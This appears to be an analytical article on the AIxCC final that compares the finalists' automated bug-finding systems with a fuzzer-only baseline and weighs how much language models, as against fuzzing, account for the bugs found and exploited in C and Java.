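The two C bugs that neither the fuzzer nor the finalists found are both in curl, in handlers for protocols the organizers made up. There were three such handlers, and *AIxCC curl details* calls them quite similar, because the faulty line in each is a crude misuse of a null pointer. The finalists triggered only one of the three. The other two are harder to trigger because the input must go through transformations such as bit shifts, AES encryption and Base64 encoding to reach the faulty line. Zhang and colleagues think the models failed because they kept making mistakes in these calculations, and that the models need tools to check each step. Triggering a bug can therefore be much harder than spotting it, and the competition rewarded only PoVs that worked.

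*FuzzingBrain V2* later found both bugs, which suggests that this explanation is right. One took 67 minutes and $111, and the other took 100 minutes and $130. In the case its developers describe, an agent found the encryption key in the source code, wrote a script to do the encryption and tried more than 100 inputs. About halfway through, a tool that traced which functions each input reached helped it find the right approach. When the developers removed such tools, the system found 28 of the 40 C bugs instead of 36, and one of the 12 they considered hard instead of nine. The system also used newer models than the finalists, which may explain part of its success.

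The other five unsolved bugs are in Java. Zhang and colleagues focus on one pdfbox harness that leads to six injected bugs, four that make the program time out and two that exhaust its memory. Timeouts look much alike from outside, so a system can't easily distinguish a new bug from one it has already found. Once the fuzzer can trigger one of the timeouts, it keeps doing so and makes little progress toward the two memory bugs, which are harder to trigger. A system could avoid this by patching the first bug and continuing with the repaired program, but no finalist tried this because it seemed complex and risky.

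### Bugs the fuzzer found and finalists missed

If the finalists found 32 of the fuzzer's 34 bugs, all seven of them missed the other two. Individual teams missed many more. Zhang and colleagues put most of these failures down to engineering problems, not to any weakness in the systems' methods of finding bugs:

- The image library libavif starts its fuzzers in an unusual way, and pdfbox downloads its own copy of Jazzer. Both broke systems that expected the standard OSS-Fuzz arrangement.
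- Wireshark's compiled harnesses, at about 455 MB each, used up some systems' disk space or memory.
- One systemd bug crashes the program only the second time it processes the input. The organizers ran each submission 100 times, but some systems tested their PoVs once, saw no crash and threw away correct answers.
- Only Trail of Bits successfully handled the dav1d overflow that AddressSanitizer cannot detect.
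- Several systems merged the five shadowsocks overflows, as mentioned earlier.

The fuzzer in the experiment faced few of these problems because the researchers had chosen the harnesses and knew which bugs to expect. The 34 bugs it found are therefore a poor standard for judging a finalist's skill, but they show how much a team could lose by running ordinary tools unreliably.

Plain fuzzing also finds bugs that a much stronger model-based system misses. *FuzzingBrain V2* missed four C bugs, in libavif, libexif, systemd and shadowsocks. The baseline fuzzer found the ones in libavif, systemd and shadowsocks, and may also have found the one in libexif. Together, the fuzzer, the finalists and FuzzingBrain V2 have now found all 40 C bugs.

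### Do language models explain the difference?

Zhang and colleagues argue by elimination that language models account for most of the finalists' advantage over the baseline fuzzer. Nearly all the finalists used parallel fuzzing similar to the baseline's, and only a few had improved it with other classical techniques, yet most found bugs that the baseline missed.

Three teams make this argument more convincing because they used little besides basic fuzzing and models. The first FuzzingBrain ran ordinary fuzzers, without even sharing seeds between them, and relied on models for everything else. It still triggered several bugs that the baseline missed. Trail of Bits used fuzzing as its only classical bug-finding technique and added seeds and PoVs written by models. Theori used slightly more classical help, namely seeds collected beforehand and the static analyzer Infer.

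Directed fuzzing is the most plausible classical explanation for success in delta mode, where the code change gives the fuzzer a target. Two finalists used it. Team Atlanta measured how close each input came to the target with its own distance formula. 42-b3yond-6ug used program slicing to find the code that can lead to the target and added coverage instrumentation only there, so the fuzzer ignored progress elsewhere. Neither team found a delta-mode bug that all the other finalists missed.

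This result shows that directed fuzzing wasn't necessary for any of the delta-mode finds, not that it was useless. A directed fuzzer might have triggered several of these bugs that other teams' agents also found, and a list of unique finds would not show that overlap. Both teams also used models to write seeds, so the competition offers no example of directed fuzzing without a model. The elimination argument depends only on directed fuzzing being unnecessary. If teams without it found the same bugs, something else must have been enough.

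Zhang and colleagues name four C bugs that finalists found but the baseline fuzzer missed in three attempts of up to six hours on 16 cores: two in curl and one each in freerdp, a remote desktop program, and mongoose, a networking library. *FuzzingBrain V2* reports that its system triggered each of the four in one to ten minutes. Its background fuzzer, working from seeds written by a model, made the two fastest finds, the curl header bug and the mongoose bug. The two experiments differ in too many ways for this to count as an ablation, but the speed suggests that the seeds mattered more than the amount of fuzzing. It also means that models can account for a find even when the fuzzer produces the crash.

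Zhang and colleagues list the main objections. The baseline could have found more bugs with a longer run, a different fuzzer or some of the teams' private seeds, though some of these possibilities are more worrying than others.

Private seeds are a serious alternative explanation for the results of five of the finalists, particularly in Java, where the public seeds were poor. They can't explain the results of Trail of Bits or the first FuzzingBrain, because neither used any.

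A newer general-purpose fuzzer seems unlikely to close the gap. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 CPU-hours to measure how far fuzzing has advanced over the years, using the leading fuzzer AFL++, and found that its ability to explore new program behavior had plateaued. However, the study measured code coverage rather than bugs, and a fuzzer built for a particular format could still do much better than a general one.

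The length and setup of the runs are harder to dismiss, at least for C. Without its SP Fuzzer, FuzzingBrain V2 found 19 of the 40 C bugs, even though its remaining fuzzer had seeds written by a model. The baseline found 30 without any model. Longer runs, different machines and the best of three attempts presumably explain most of the difference. But if two fuzzing setups can differ by 11 on the same bugs, setup could also explain a gain of eight C bugs. The finalists also ran seven separate fuzzing setups, and one of them may have been luckier or better configured.

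The evidence is much stronger for Java. The finalists found 14 bugs beyond the four the fuzzer found, and more computing would probably not have let the fuzzer find the rest. Better seeds might have helped it find some of them, but most finalists also used models to write seeds.

The baseline can't show how the models helped. When a system found a bug that plain fuzzing missed, its model could have written a good seed or the complete PoV. Distinguishing the two requires logs that record which module produced each input, such as the winning team's.

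It also cannot replace an ablation. Zhang and colleagues say they did not perform one, and that the most accurate method would be to move all the teams' techniques to one platform and measure each with the same resources. They considered this too expensive because the systems are large, differ greatly from one another and make heavy use of paid models. The OSS-CRS platform already includes a simple fuzzer that uses no language model and could serve as the control. However, when Chin and colleagues described the platform in March 2026, they had moved only Team Atlanta's system to it and listed comparing techniques across teams as future work.

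## What do the winning team's logs show?

In the AIxCC final, most of Team Atlanta's PoVs came from parts of its system that use no language model during a run. Kim and colleagues traced 118 verified PoVs through the competition logs. Parts without a model, mainly an ordinary fuzzer, produced 69 (58%). Parts in which a model leads the search for an input produced 15 (13%). Modules that mix models with fuzzing produced 33, and the origin of one is unknown. These counts credit only the part that took the final step, so they don't show which parts each find needed.

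### Three bug finders in one system

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, contains three bug finders: Atlantis-C for C programs, Atlantis-Java for Java programs, and Atlantis-Multilang for both. In a blog post after the final, Team Atlanta says that separate groups built the three with different methods so that a fault in one would not stop the others. Each C task went to Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Multilang, and each Java task went to Atlantis-Java and Atlantis-Multilang. The two bug finders working on a task had equal language model budgets and, by default, equal shares of the computing power that remained after fixed costs.

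Atlantis-C is mainly a fuzzing system. It combines three fuzzers (libFuzzer, AFL++ and one built with the LibAFL toolkit), which need heavily modified builds of the program. Language models support the fuzzers. One matches the harness to a seed collection the team had gathered from more than 400 projects and sorted into 90 categories. Another writes Python scripts that generate inputs. If a fuzzer saves no new seed for two minutes, a model analyzes how the program ran on a recent input and suggests variations.

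In delta mode, a model also picks lines in the code change as targets for Bullseye, the team's directed fuzzer. In tests on 11 practice targets, Bullseye caused the crash faster than AFL++ on seven. On one of those seven, Bullseye succeeded in four out of five runs and AFL++ in none. A PoV from Atlantis-C could therefore be due to a model, directed fuzzing or a good seed collection, and the published credits don't distinguish between them.

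Atlantis-Multilang is more cautious in its engineering, since it adds no special instrumentation to the program, but it relies more heavily on models. Its six input generators use models to different degrees, so that the module could keep working if the model budget ran out or a provider went offline:

- The plain fuzzer runs the supplied harness with libFuzzer or Jazzer.
- The hybrid fuzzer uses concolic execution.
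- The dictionary generator asks a model for keywords that matter to a particular function and inserts them into inputs.
- The Testlang generator asks a model to work out the harness's input format and describe it in Testlang, the team's own notation. Ordinary code then generates and mutates inputs that follow the description.
- MLLA-Standalone has a model write Python scripts that generate inputs.
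- MLLA (Multilang-LLM-Agent) is a group of agents that work out which functions call which, look for bug candidates, and write inputs or scripts aimed at them.

The hybrid fuzzer needs no model during a run, but a model helped to build it. Concolic execution loses track of the input when the program calls an external function that the tool can't follow. SymCC, the tool behind the hybrid fuzzer for C, came with descriptions of only 30 C standard library functions. The team had a model write more descriptions in Python before the competition, and checked the results by comparing runs on different inputs.

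### Which parts produced the 118 PoVs

The logs cover 1,003 PoVs. Kim and colleagues count a PoV as verified if it crashed the program in a copy of the organizers' environment, did not crash the old version of the code in a delta-mode task, and had a stack trace that differed from those of earlier finds. Of these PoVs, 118 met the conditions, 151 were duplicates, and the other 734 did not pass.

| Language | Module | PoVs | Verified | Duplicates | Share of verified PoVs |
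|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Atlantis-Multilang | 217 | 76 | 1 | 64.4% |
| C | Atlantis-C | 185 | 18 | 68 | 15.3% |
| Java | Atlantis-Java | 424 | 15 | 73 | 12.7% |
| Java | Atlantis-Multilang | 176 | 8 | 9 | 6.8% |
| Unknown | Unknown | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Total | | 1,003 | 118 | 151 | 100% |

Atlantis-Multilang produced 84 of the verified PoVs, and only for this module do the logs identify the individual generator:

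| Source in Atlantis-Multilang | Model use during the run | PoVs | Verified | Share of all 118 | Successful patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given corpus | None | 9 | 9 | 7.6% | 2 |
| Plain fuzzer | None | 280 | 58 | 49.2% | 20 |
| Hybrid fuzzer | None | 4 | 2 | 1.7% | 1 |
| Dictionary generator | Low | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Testlang generator | Medium | 32 | 8 | 6.8% | 2 |
| MLLA | High | 39 | 7 | 5.9% | 4 |
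| Corpus shared with other modules | Other | 23 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 393 | 84 | 71.2% | 29 |

The parts without a model, which are the given corpus, the plain fuzzer and the hybrid fuzzer, produced 9 + 58 + 2 = 69 PoVs. Testlang and MLLA produced 8 + 7 = 15. That leaves 18 from Atlantis-C, 15 from Atlantis-Java and one of unknown origin. Even if a model had written all 34 of these, the parts without a model would still have produced the majority, 69 of 118.

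The nine PoVs from the given corpus were seed files that came with the tasks, and they crashed the program without any mutation. On three harnesses, nothing else in Atlantis succeeded. Fuzzing and models contributed little to these finds, which mostly show that some of the bugs were very easy to trigger.

The dictionary generator was credited with no crashes, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that such simple help needs a deeper understanding of the program. This is weak evidence, because a dictionary keyword usually just gets an input past one comparison, and another generator may get the credit for the crash.

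The shared-corpus row comes from a mistake. Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java were supposed to put only seeds in a directory they shared with Atlantis-Multilang, but they also put PoVs there. Atlantis-Multilang ran the files, detected crashes and reported 23 PoVs as its own. None counted as verified, so the mistake did not change the main percentages, but it shows how easily one module's work can be logged as another's.

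The logs are incomplete because unstable servers cut some of them short, which is why one PoV has no known source. If the missing entries came mainly from particular modules or tasks, the shares would be wrong by an unknown amount. Some of the 118 PoVs may also have turned out to be duplicates or failed the organizers' manual review after the competition.

A larger problem is that the 118 PoVs represent far fewer bugs. The organizers credited Team Atlanta with 43 injected vulnerabilities, so even with a few previously unknown bugs added, there were more than two verified PoVs per bug. The libexif project had two injected bugs, but its two harnesses produced 25 of the PoVs. Five harnesses for libxml2, an XML library, produced seven PoVs, although the project had one injected bug. Both projects appeared only in delta mode, where older bugs did not count, so most of these PoVs probably trigger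 the same few bugs with different stack traces.

Successful patches offer a rough check on whether repeated PoVs distort the shares. Teams lost points for repeated patches for the same bug, so Atlantis tried to submit only one per bug. Its 41 successful patches are close to the number of injected bugs it found. PoVs from parts without a model led to 23 of these patches (56%), and PoVs from Testlang and MLLA led to six (15%). The other 12 (29%) belong to Atlantis-C, Atlantis-Java and the unknown source. These shares are almost the same as before, so repeated PoVs don't seem to explain the plain fuzzer's large share. The check leaves out bugs that Atlantis could not patch.

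### Counting harnesses instead of PoVs

Kim and colleagues also list which parts succeeded on each harness. Counting harnesses keeps a single harness with many PoVs, such as libexif's, from dominating the result. The list includes parts that produced only duplicates, so a part can appear even if another was faster.

| Parts that succeeded on the harness | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Only parts without a model | 25 | 2 |
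| Only Testlang or MLLA | 3 | 1 |
| Only Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java | 2 | 7 |
| Parts of more than one of these kinds | 5 | 3 |
| All harnesses with a verified PoV | 35 | 13 |

The total is 48 harnesses. Kim and colleagues report 54 with verified PoVs, or 62 including those with only duplicates. Their figures count a harness once for each module that succeeded on it.

The C harness results favor the plain fuzzer even more strongly than the PoV count does. Components that don't use a language model also succeeded on all five C harnesses in the mixed row, bringing their total to 30 out of 35. On one libexif harness, almost every kind of generator in the system produced a PoV.

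However, many of these successes were easy. Fifteen of the 25 harnesses in the top row belong to Wireshark and systemd, two of the three deliberately easy projects. Another four belong to libxml2 and probably lead to its single injected bug. That leaves six harnesses, too few to support a general claim about harder C bugs.

The three C harnesses on which only a model-driven part succeeded are quite different. Testlang produced the PoV for a freerdp harness that reads security certificates, a highly structured format. MLLA succeeded on curl's harness for the file transfer protocol FTP and on a Wireshark harness for wireless network traffic. The fuzzer-only baseline also missed a bug in freerdp, possibly the same one, but the list doesn't identify individual bugs.

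The harness list may still understate what the agents found. All ten of Atlantis-Multilang's duplicates came through the shared corpus, and none came from its own generators. The other modules had many repeated crashes, so Atlantis-Multilang probably removed its own repeats before reporting. If so, the list would omit any crash that MLLA triggered for a bug the plain fuzzer had already found.

The Java results look very different. Atlantis-Java succeeded on ten of the 13 harnesses, and the plain fuzzer succeeded on five. Atlantis-Java was the only module to succeed on seven harnesses. One of those seven reads XFA forms in pdfbox, the format involved in one of the bugs that the fuzzer-only baseline missed.

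These seven harnesses come close to a controlled comparison. Atlantis-Multilang ran an ordinary Jazzer on the same programs, with a similar computing budget, and found nothing that counted. Unless it was luck, something in Atlantis-Java must have helped. That was not necessarily a language model, because the module also has improved fuzzers, directed fuzzing and concolic execution.

The Java sample is also small and incomplete. The project that Atlantis silently failed on was Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files. According to Zhang and colleagues, POI had seven of the 23 injected Java bugs, so the logs contain no information about nearly a third of them.

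### Did the plain fuzzer work alone?

The plain fuzzer's credits aren't a fair measure of fuzzing without models, because Atlantis was built to share seeds. Atlantis-C tests seeds from all its fuzzers and model-written scripts, and from Atlantis-Multilang. When a seed reaches new code, Atlantis-C adds it to a master corpus and sends it to its own fuzzers and to Atlantis-Multilang. Team Atlanta's blog post describes sharing between the modules as minimal, which may be true of their code, but the modules exchanged seeds throughout a run.

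Atlantis-Multilang also uses a model's suggestions to decide which seeds to mutate. MLLA marks the lines that an input has to execute to reach a suspected bug. When the module chooses a seed, half the time it makes a weighted random choice that favors seeds covering more of these lines. A quarter of the time it picks from seeds that cover at least one of them, and the remaining quarter it chooses completely at random. Even tracing the PoV back to its original seed would not reveal this kind of help.

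Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their figures omit such contributions. In the practice rounds, the final and their own tests, they observed that each part extended the system's coverage, which let other parts, including the plain fuzzer, find bugs later. They don't say how often this happened.

The team concludes from the results that a bug-finding system needs solid fuzzing and engineering first, with models added where they justify their cost. The blog post similarly says that AI alone is not enough and that traditional program analysis remains essential. Even so, Kim and colleagues write that the team began the competition as AI skeptics and ended it as strong advocates of using language models for security work.

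This is sensible advice for someone building such a system, because an ordinary fuzzer costs little, runs reliably and finds easy bugs quickly. But Atlantis may have needed its plain fuzzer less than the credits suggest. The background fuzzer in *FuzzingBrain V2* also had 58% of the credits, and it proved almost dispensable. With more time, Atlantis's agents might also have found many of the bugs credited to its fuzzer.

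The fuzzer-only baseline helps show whether the fuzzer needed the models. It succeeded on 30 of the 40 C bugs, which suggests that most of the plain fuzzer's C finds did not depend on model-written seeds, even though such seeds were available. The baseline did much worse in Java, so there is more reason to suspect that the plain fuzzer's few finds there had help from the models.

### How Atlantis-Java uses models

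Atlantis-Java is built around sinks, which are calls to functions that are dangerous if an attacker controls their input, such as functions that open files or run commands. It divides the work into reaching a sink and then exploiting it. The sanitizer reports a bug only if an input does both.

A practice bug from the semifinal, in the automation server Jenkins, shows why a model can help. The program runs a command taken from a web request, but only if the request contains a particular header whose value has the right cryptographic hash. A fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing that value, but a model can read it in the source code and put it in the request.

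Four of the module's eight main components use a language model. One makes dictionaries, and another, DeepGenerator, explores the code and writes Python scripts that produce starting seeds. In the team's tests, these seeds increased the code covered in ten minutes of fuzzing by almost 3,000% in the most extreme case, but by more than 40% on only a little over a fifth of the projects. The team measured code coverage, not the number of bugs found.

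The path-based PoV generator attempts both steps. It uses static analysis to find sinks and a chain of calls from the harness to each one, then gives the code along that chain to a model. The model writes a script that produces an input, and a debugger checks how far along the chain the input gets. On a chain with four locations, reaching the second scores 0.4, reaching the sink without triggering the bug scores 0.8, and triggering it scores 1. The generator gives the model the point where the last attempt failed and tries again, with four models in turn, until an input triggers the bug or the score stops improving. It also passes unsuccessful inputs to the fuzzers as seeds.

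The classical components can solve some of the same problems as the models. The team's concolic engine for Java increased branch coverage of an image library by about 9.5% when it started from the results of an hour's fuzzing. It can also work out the conditions, including an exact timestamp, for a command-injection bug in commons-compress from a practice round. The team found that fuzzing alone often struggled with such bugs. It would therefore be wrong to credit models with all 15 of Atlantis-Java's verified PoVs.

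### ExpKit and the last step to an exploit

The fourth component, ExpKit, works on sinks that a fuzzer has reached but failed to exploit. Kim and colleagues tested it separately, and their results give clearer evidence of a model's contribution than the competition logs do.

They began by running fuzzers on 42 Java vulnerabilities from their own benchmark, with more than 100 processor cores for eight hours on each harness. The fuzzers exploited 15 of the vulnerabilities and never reached the sinks of 11. In the other 16 cases, they reached the sink but could not trigger the bug. The team found four reasons for this:

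| Why the fuzzers failed at the sink | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The exploit needed complex conditions, several function calls or a special format | 9 |
| The fuzzers had too many inputs that reached the sink and did not focus on useful mutations | 4 |
| The dangerous function lacked the instrumentation that guides the fuzzer | 2 |
| The exploit needed a longer sequence than the fuzzer's feedback could guide it toward | 1 |

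For each input that reaches a sink, ExpKit prompts a model to write a new input that triggers the bug. The prompt includes the source files involved, a description of the vulnerability, the call stack and the bytes of the original input. A fuzzer then briefly mutates the model's answers, without looking for new coverage because the inputs already reach the sink.

ExpKit exploited 13 of the 16 remaining vulnerabilities, six of them with a single question to OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. With the 15 that the fuzzers had exploited, the total was 28 out of 42. The three failures needed several rounds of work and specialized tools, which ExpKit did not have.

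The fuzzers had already used more than 800 core-hours per harness, so a little extra fuzzing would probably not have produced the same gain. Better classical tools might have produced some of it, since seven of the 16 failures had causes that better instrumentation, feedback or seed selection could perhaps fix. But even if ExpKit solved all seven, it must also have solved at least six of the other nine, which required complex reasoning.

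The test doesn't show what a model could do without a fuzzer. ExpKit started from inputs that the fuzzers had found, and a fuzzer could mutate ExpKit's near misses into working exploits. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 exploits needed that final mutation. They also used their own benchmark and gave ExpKit only cases where fuzzing had failed, so the 81% success rate may not apply to other bugs. The competition logs don't separate ExpKit's results from the rest of Atlantis-Java's.

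### Later work on the Java techniques

The team has since developed these techniques into GONDAR, the Java system described earlier. Its exploitation agent, the successor to ExpKit, can explore the code, run its own scripts and correct them after seeing the results. Fleischer and colleagues also removed components in their test on 54 vulnerabilities.

With GPT-5 as its model, the full system reached 42 vulnerable sinks and exploited 37. It exploited only 18 without the exploitation agent, and reached only 29 without the exploration agent. The large drop in exploits supports the earlier result for ExpKit, and this comparison is fairer because both versions were tested on all the vulnerabilities, including those a fuzzer could exploit.

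Directed fuzzing, by contrast, added little. The researchers gave a directed version of Jazzer the exact locations of the vulnerable sinks, which no system would have in practice. It exploited 12 vulnerabilities, while ordinary Jazzer exploited eight. This makes it less likely that directed fuzzing explains most of Atlantis-Java's success in the final, though GONDAR is a later system and the bugs were different.

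The new study also measured how often the fuzzer completes an exploit that the agent started, a question the ExpKit test left open. When the exploitation agent failed, a few minutes of focused fuzzing on its attempts turned between 17% and 43% of the failures into working exploits, depending on the model. A method that credits whichever part took the final step would credit these to the fuzzer. If the same thing happened often in Atlantis, the 58% for parts without a model is too high an estimate of what fuzzing achieved by itself.

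Fleischer and colleagues also count the distinct bugs behind some of the competition's Java PoVs. They report that the early version of GONDAR in Atlantis-Java found seven planted vulnerabilities and three previously unknown ones. Four of the seven let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, two let an attacker run commands, and one allowed another kind of injection attack.

Atlantis-Java was designed to find these kinds of bug. Its path-based generator normally ignores code that might run out of memory or take too long, because almost every program contains too much of it. The exception is delta mode, where a model can look for such code within a short change. About half of the injected Java bugs were of this type, so success with sinks is weak evidence of how well the module would handle the rest.

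The blog post promised a further analysis of how effective each technique was in the final. For Atlantis-Multilang, the most useful experiment would be to switch off its model-based generators, block seeds from the other modules and count the bugs it still finds. The OSS-CRS platform would suit this experiment because it controls which seeds systems exchange, as Chin and colleagues describe.

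## What do the other finalists' results show?

The finalist 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 bugs in AIxCC, the second most, though it hardly used language models to look for them. It built its system around fuzzers, gave models supporting jobs such as writing seeds, and spent about $1,100 on them. Team Atlanta spent $29,400 on models and found 43 bugs. Theori, which built its system around LLM agents, spent $11,500 and found 34. Theori's system stopped scoring partway through the round, which probably accounts for much of the gap between it and 42-b3yond-6ug. Those two teams also did well on different kinds of program. For both reasons, the totals are only weak evidence that models add little.

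### The seven systems side by side

The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues. The discovery score is the points a team earned for PoVs, after a deduction for inaccurate submissions.

| Team (system) | How models helped to find bugs | Spent on models | Spent on computing | Score in C | Score in Java | Discovery score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | Seeds, input generators and PoV-writing agents, alongside several kinds of fuzzing | $29,400 | $73,900 | 52.6 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 43 |
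| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | Seeds and the choice of a starting corpus | $1,100 | $38,700 | 49.1 | 21.1 | 70.1 | 41 |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | Agents that look for bugs and write PoVs, with fuzzing as a backup | $11,500 | $20,300 | 22.7 | 31.6 | 54.3 | 34 |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | Seeds for standard fuzzers, plus an agent that writes PoVs | $21,100 | $18,500 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 52.4 | 28 |
| Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | Ten strategies for writing PoVs directly, next to one basic fuzzer | $12,200 | $63,200 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 52.3 | 28 |
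| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | Grammars, seeds and PoV-writing agents in a system of 53 components | $2,900 | $54,900 | 31.4 | 16.5 | 47.8 | 28 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | Seeds, plus bug candidates used only for patching | $600 | $7,100 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Each team's number of bugs is its counted PoVs multiplied by the share that were correct, which for Theori is 55 × 61.8%, or 34. The counts mix injected bugs with previously unknown ones. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that six of the 28 bugs their own system found were previously unknown. The team's score supports this, because the other 22 could have earned at most 44 points. Team Atlanta's technical report treats all 43 of its bugs as injected, so the counts may not be fully consistent.

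### What the spending figures measure

Ranking the teams by model spending gives almost the same order as ranking them by final score, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain swapped. The rank correlation is 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation between model spending and bugs found is only 0.44, and it drops to 0.09 without Lacrosse, whose system crashed early.

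Patching probably explains the difference. A patch earned up to six points and a PoV up to two, and every team used models to write patches. 42-b3yond-6ug ranked second at finding bugs but sixth overall because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

Patching also makes the spending figures a poor measure of how much models helped to find bugs, because the totals cover everything a team used models for and no breakdown separates finding bugs from fixing them. Low spending also doesn't prove that the model had little effect. 42-b3yond-6ug spent $1,100, about $23 per scored task, but having a model write a script that generates seeds can cost very little, and one good seed may lead a fuzzer to several bugs.

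The two designs look much more alike in total cost per bug. Including computing costs, 42-b3yond-6ug spent about $970 per bug and Theori about $935. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400, although part of that paid for its much more successful patching.

### Fuzzing-centered teams did better in C, model-centered teams in Java

In C, 42-b3yond-6ug almost matched Team Atlanta, with 49.1 points to 52.6. The two teams that relied most on models, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, each scored less than half as many points as either of those teams. But in Java, Theori came first and Fuzzing Brain second, while 42-b3yond-6ug scored a third less than Theori. Team Atlanta's Java score would presumably have been higher if its system had not failed on Apache POI.

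The awards for previously unknown bugs fit this pattern. At the ceremony, Carney credited Theori with the most real-world finds in Java. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* lists a badge for the most PoVs for Java bugs that the organizers had not planted. Both teams may have come first because one award counts bugs and the other counts PoVs, the inputs that trigger them.

This pattern fits the fuzzer-only baseline, which also did far better in C than in Java. A team with strong fuzzers could find most of the C bugs without much help from a model. In Java, where ordinary fuzzing did badly, agents that read the code and write a complete input could contribute more.

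42-b3yond-6ug still did much better in Java than plain fuzzing. A bug was worth at most two points, so its 21.1 points mean it found at least 11 bugs. Some of these may have been previously unknown and so outside the baseline's count. But Zhang and colleagues report that six finalists each found seven to 16 injected bugs that the baseline missed. Lacrosse found only one bug in total, so 42-b3yond-6ug must be among the six. A system can therefore find many bugs that plain fuzzing misses even if its models never write a PoV.

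The model-written seeds are only one possible reason. The system also had directed fuzzing and its own C fuzzer, and it started with an unusual corpus. According to *Two-year Recap*, an account by core team member lkmidas, the team collected inputs that had triggered public vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects and sorted them by file type. For a project without its own collection, a small LLM agent chose which file types to use. Since many of the injected bugs were modeled on old ones, an input that triggered an old bug may already have been close to triggering a new one. This would be a simple explanation that depends little on either models or better fuzzing, but nobody seems to have tested it.

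### How quickly the teams found their bugs

The scores also give a rough estimate of each team's speed. Under Sheng and colleagues' formula, a PoV's value fell steadily from two points at the start of a task to one at the end. Carney reports that, before the deduction for accuracy, Fuzzing Brain had 54.81 points for 28 bugs, or 1.96 per bug. Its average PoV therefore came after about 4% of the available time, or about 15 minutes into a six-hour task.

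The same calculation gives 13% for Trail of Bits and 15% for Team Atlanta. It gives 28 or 29% for 42-b3yond-6ug, Shellphish and Theori, which is about an hour and three quarters of a six-hour task.

Duplicate PoVs make these estimates less reliable. As lkmidas explains, the organizers scored only the last PoV a team submitted for each bug, so a team with many duplicates looks slower than it was. 42-b3yond-6ug was deliberately cautious about discarding possible duplicates and probably submitted many.

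Fuzzing Brain's speed is consistent with its claim that it relied mostly on models, but fast finds could also come from fuzzers. A model that reads a code change can write a PoV within minutes, and fuzzers trigger easy bugs within seconds.

### What the teams say found their bugs

#### Fuzzing Brain

Sheng and colleagues make the strongest claim for models. They report that Fuzzing Brain's model strategies found nearly all the PoVs, while libFuzzer found only one or two. These counts cover the three unscored exhibition rounds before the final, and they do not give the total number of PoVs.

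FuzzingBrain's *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, later repeats the claim without that qualification, under competition results and next to the figures for the final. Trail of Bits gave a similar estimate of about 90% for direct AI reasoning in its preview of the final. Neither is a count from the final. The team cannot make such a count from its logs because it stored most of them on temporary cloud machines that disappeared after the competition.

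The team's basic strategy for a code change works as follows:

1. The model receives the change, the source code of the harness, and advice about the programming language and the sanitizer.
2. It writes a Python script that produces one input file.
3. The system runs the harness on that file, without any fuzzing, and checks for a crash.
4. If there is no crash, the model receives the harness's output and a summary of which functions and branches the input reached, and then tries again.
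5. After five failed attempts, the system moves on to the next of five models.

In more advanced strategies, the system prompts the model for five inputs at a time, names a type of weakness to look for, or provides a chain of function calls that leads to the changed code. In full mode, where there is no code change to analyze, the system first uses static analysis to list the functions a harness can reach, and a model then ranks them by how likely they are to be vulnerable.

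A fuzzer doesn't have to mutate the PoVs from these strategies, so crediting them to the model is more straightforward than in many other systems. The count is still a form of final-step attribution, and the fuzzer was at a disadvantage because it had no pre-collected seeds and the system deleted files from its corpus after ten minutes to save space. A stronger fuzzing setup would probably have reached some of the same bugs first. Sheng and colleagues think they missed PoVs by not adding other fuzzers such as AFL++.

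The credits could also overstate libFuzzer's share. Model-written inputs that failed to crash the program went into libFuzzer's corpus, so even the one or two bugs credited to it may have started from a model's input.

#### Theori

Theori also relied mainly on models, but it put more effort into choosing which bugs to pursue. Theori (2025) describes a pipeline that can produce PoVs without fuzzing. In C, the static analyzer Infer supplied some of the bug candidates, and about 99.9% of those were false alarms. The team did not get Infer working for Java in time, so Infer did not contribute to its first place in Java.

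Models also read the code directly, either one function at a time or in large chunks. A model then rated each candidate bug for about a tenth of a cent. An agent examined at most the top fifth more thoroughly, at about 50 cents each. Those that passed went to the agents that write PoVs.

An agent in RoboDuck writes an input encoder before it tries to trigger a bug. The encoder is a function that turns meaningful values, such as a user name and password, into the bytes the harness expects. The agent tests it with a debugger by checking that each value arrives in the right variable. Agents working on other bugs reached through the same harness can then reuse the encoder. This separates working out the input format from triggering the bug, which three different models attempt at the same time.

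Theori does not say how many bugs each part found. It does say that reading the code with a language model found several bugs that traditional techniques had missed, and that the fuzzer sometimes used an agent's failed inputs to crash the target before the agent could. Crediting each bug to the part that completed the final step would count those finds as the fuzzer's.

#### Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits used models both to support the fuzzers and to look for bugs independently. *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), a talk by members of the team, lists three tasks for the model: writing the first seeds for a harness, writing inputs to reach a function that the fuzzers have barely covered, and looking for vulnerabilities and trying to write PoVs for them. The third task was the most expensive. The talk reports 28 bugs, including at least one with a PoV that no other team had, but does not identify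 which task or fuzzer produced them.

Buttercup also shows that a team's reputation can be a poor guide to how its system uses models. The system had an agent for writing PoVs, and Trail of Bits spent 19 times as much on models as 42-b3yond-6ug. Before the code was public, lkmidas considered Buttercup the closest of all the systems to BugBuster and believed it used models only for seeds and patches.

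#### 42-b3yond-6ug

42-b3yond-6ug chose its fuzzing-centered design largely for reliability. In the semifinal, build errors had stopped its system on one or two of the five projects. The team then chose techniques it already trusted and tested them heavily, eventually on about 80 known bugs in 40 projects. Its system, BugBuster, ran three kinds of fuzzer at large scale, while an LLM agent wrote Python scripts to generate seeds that covered as much code as possible.

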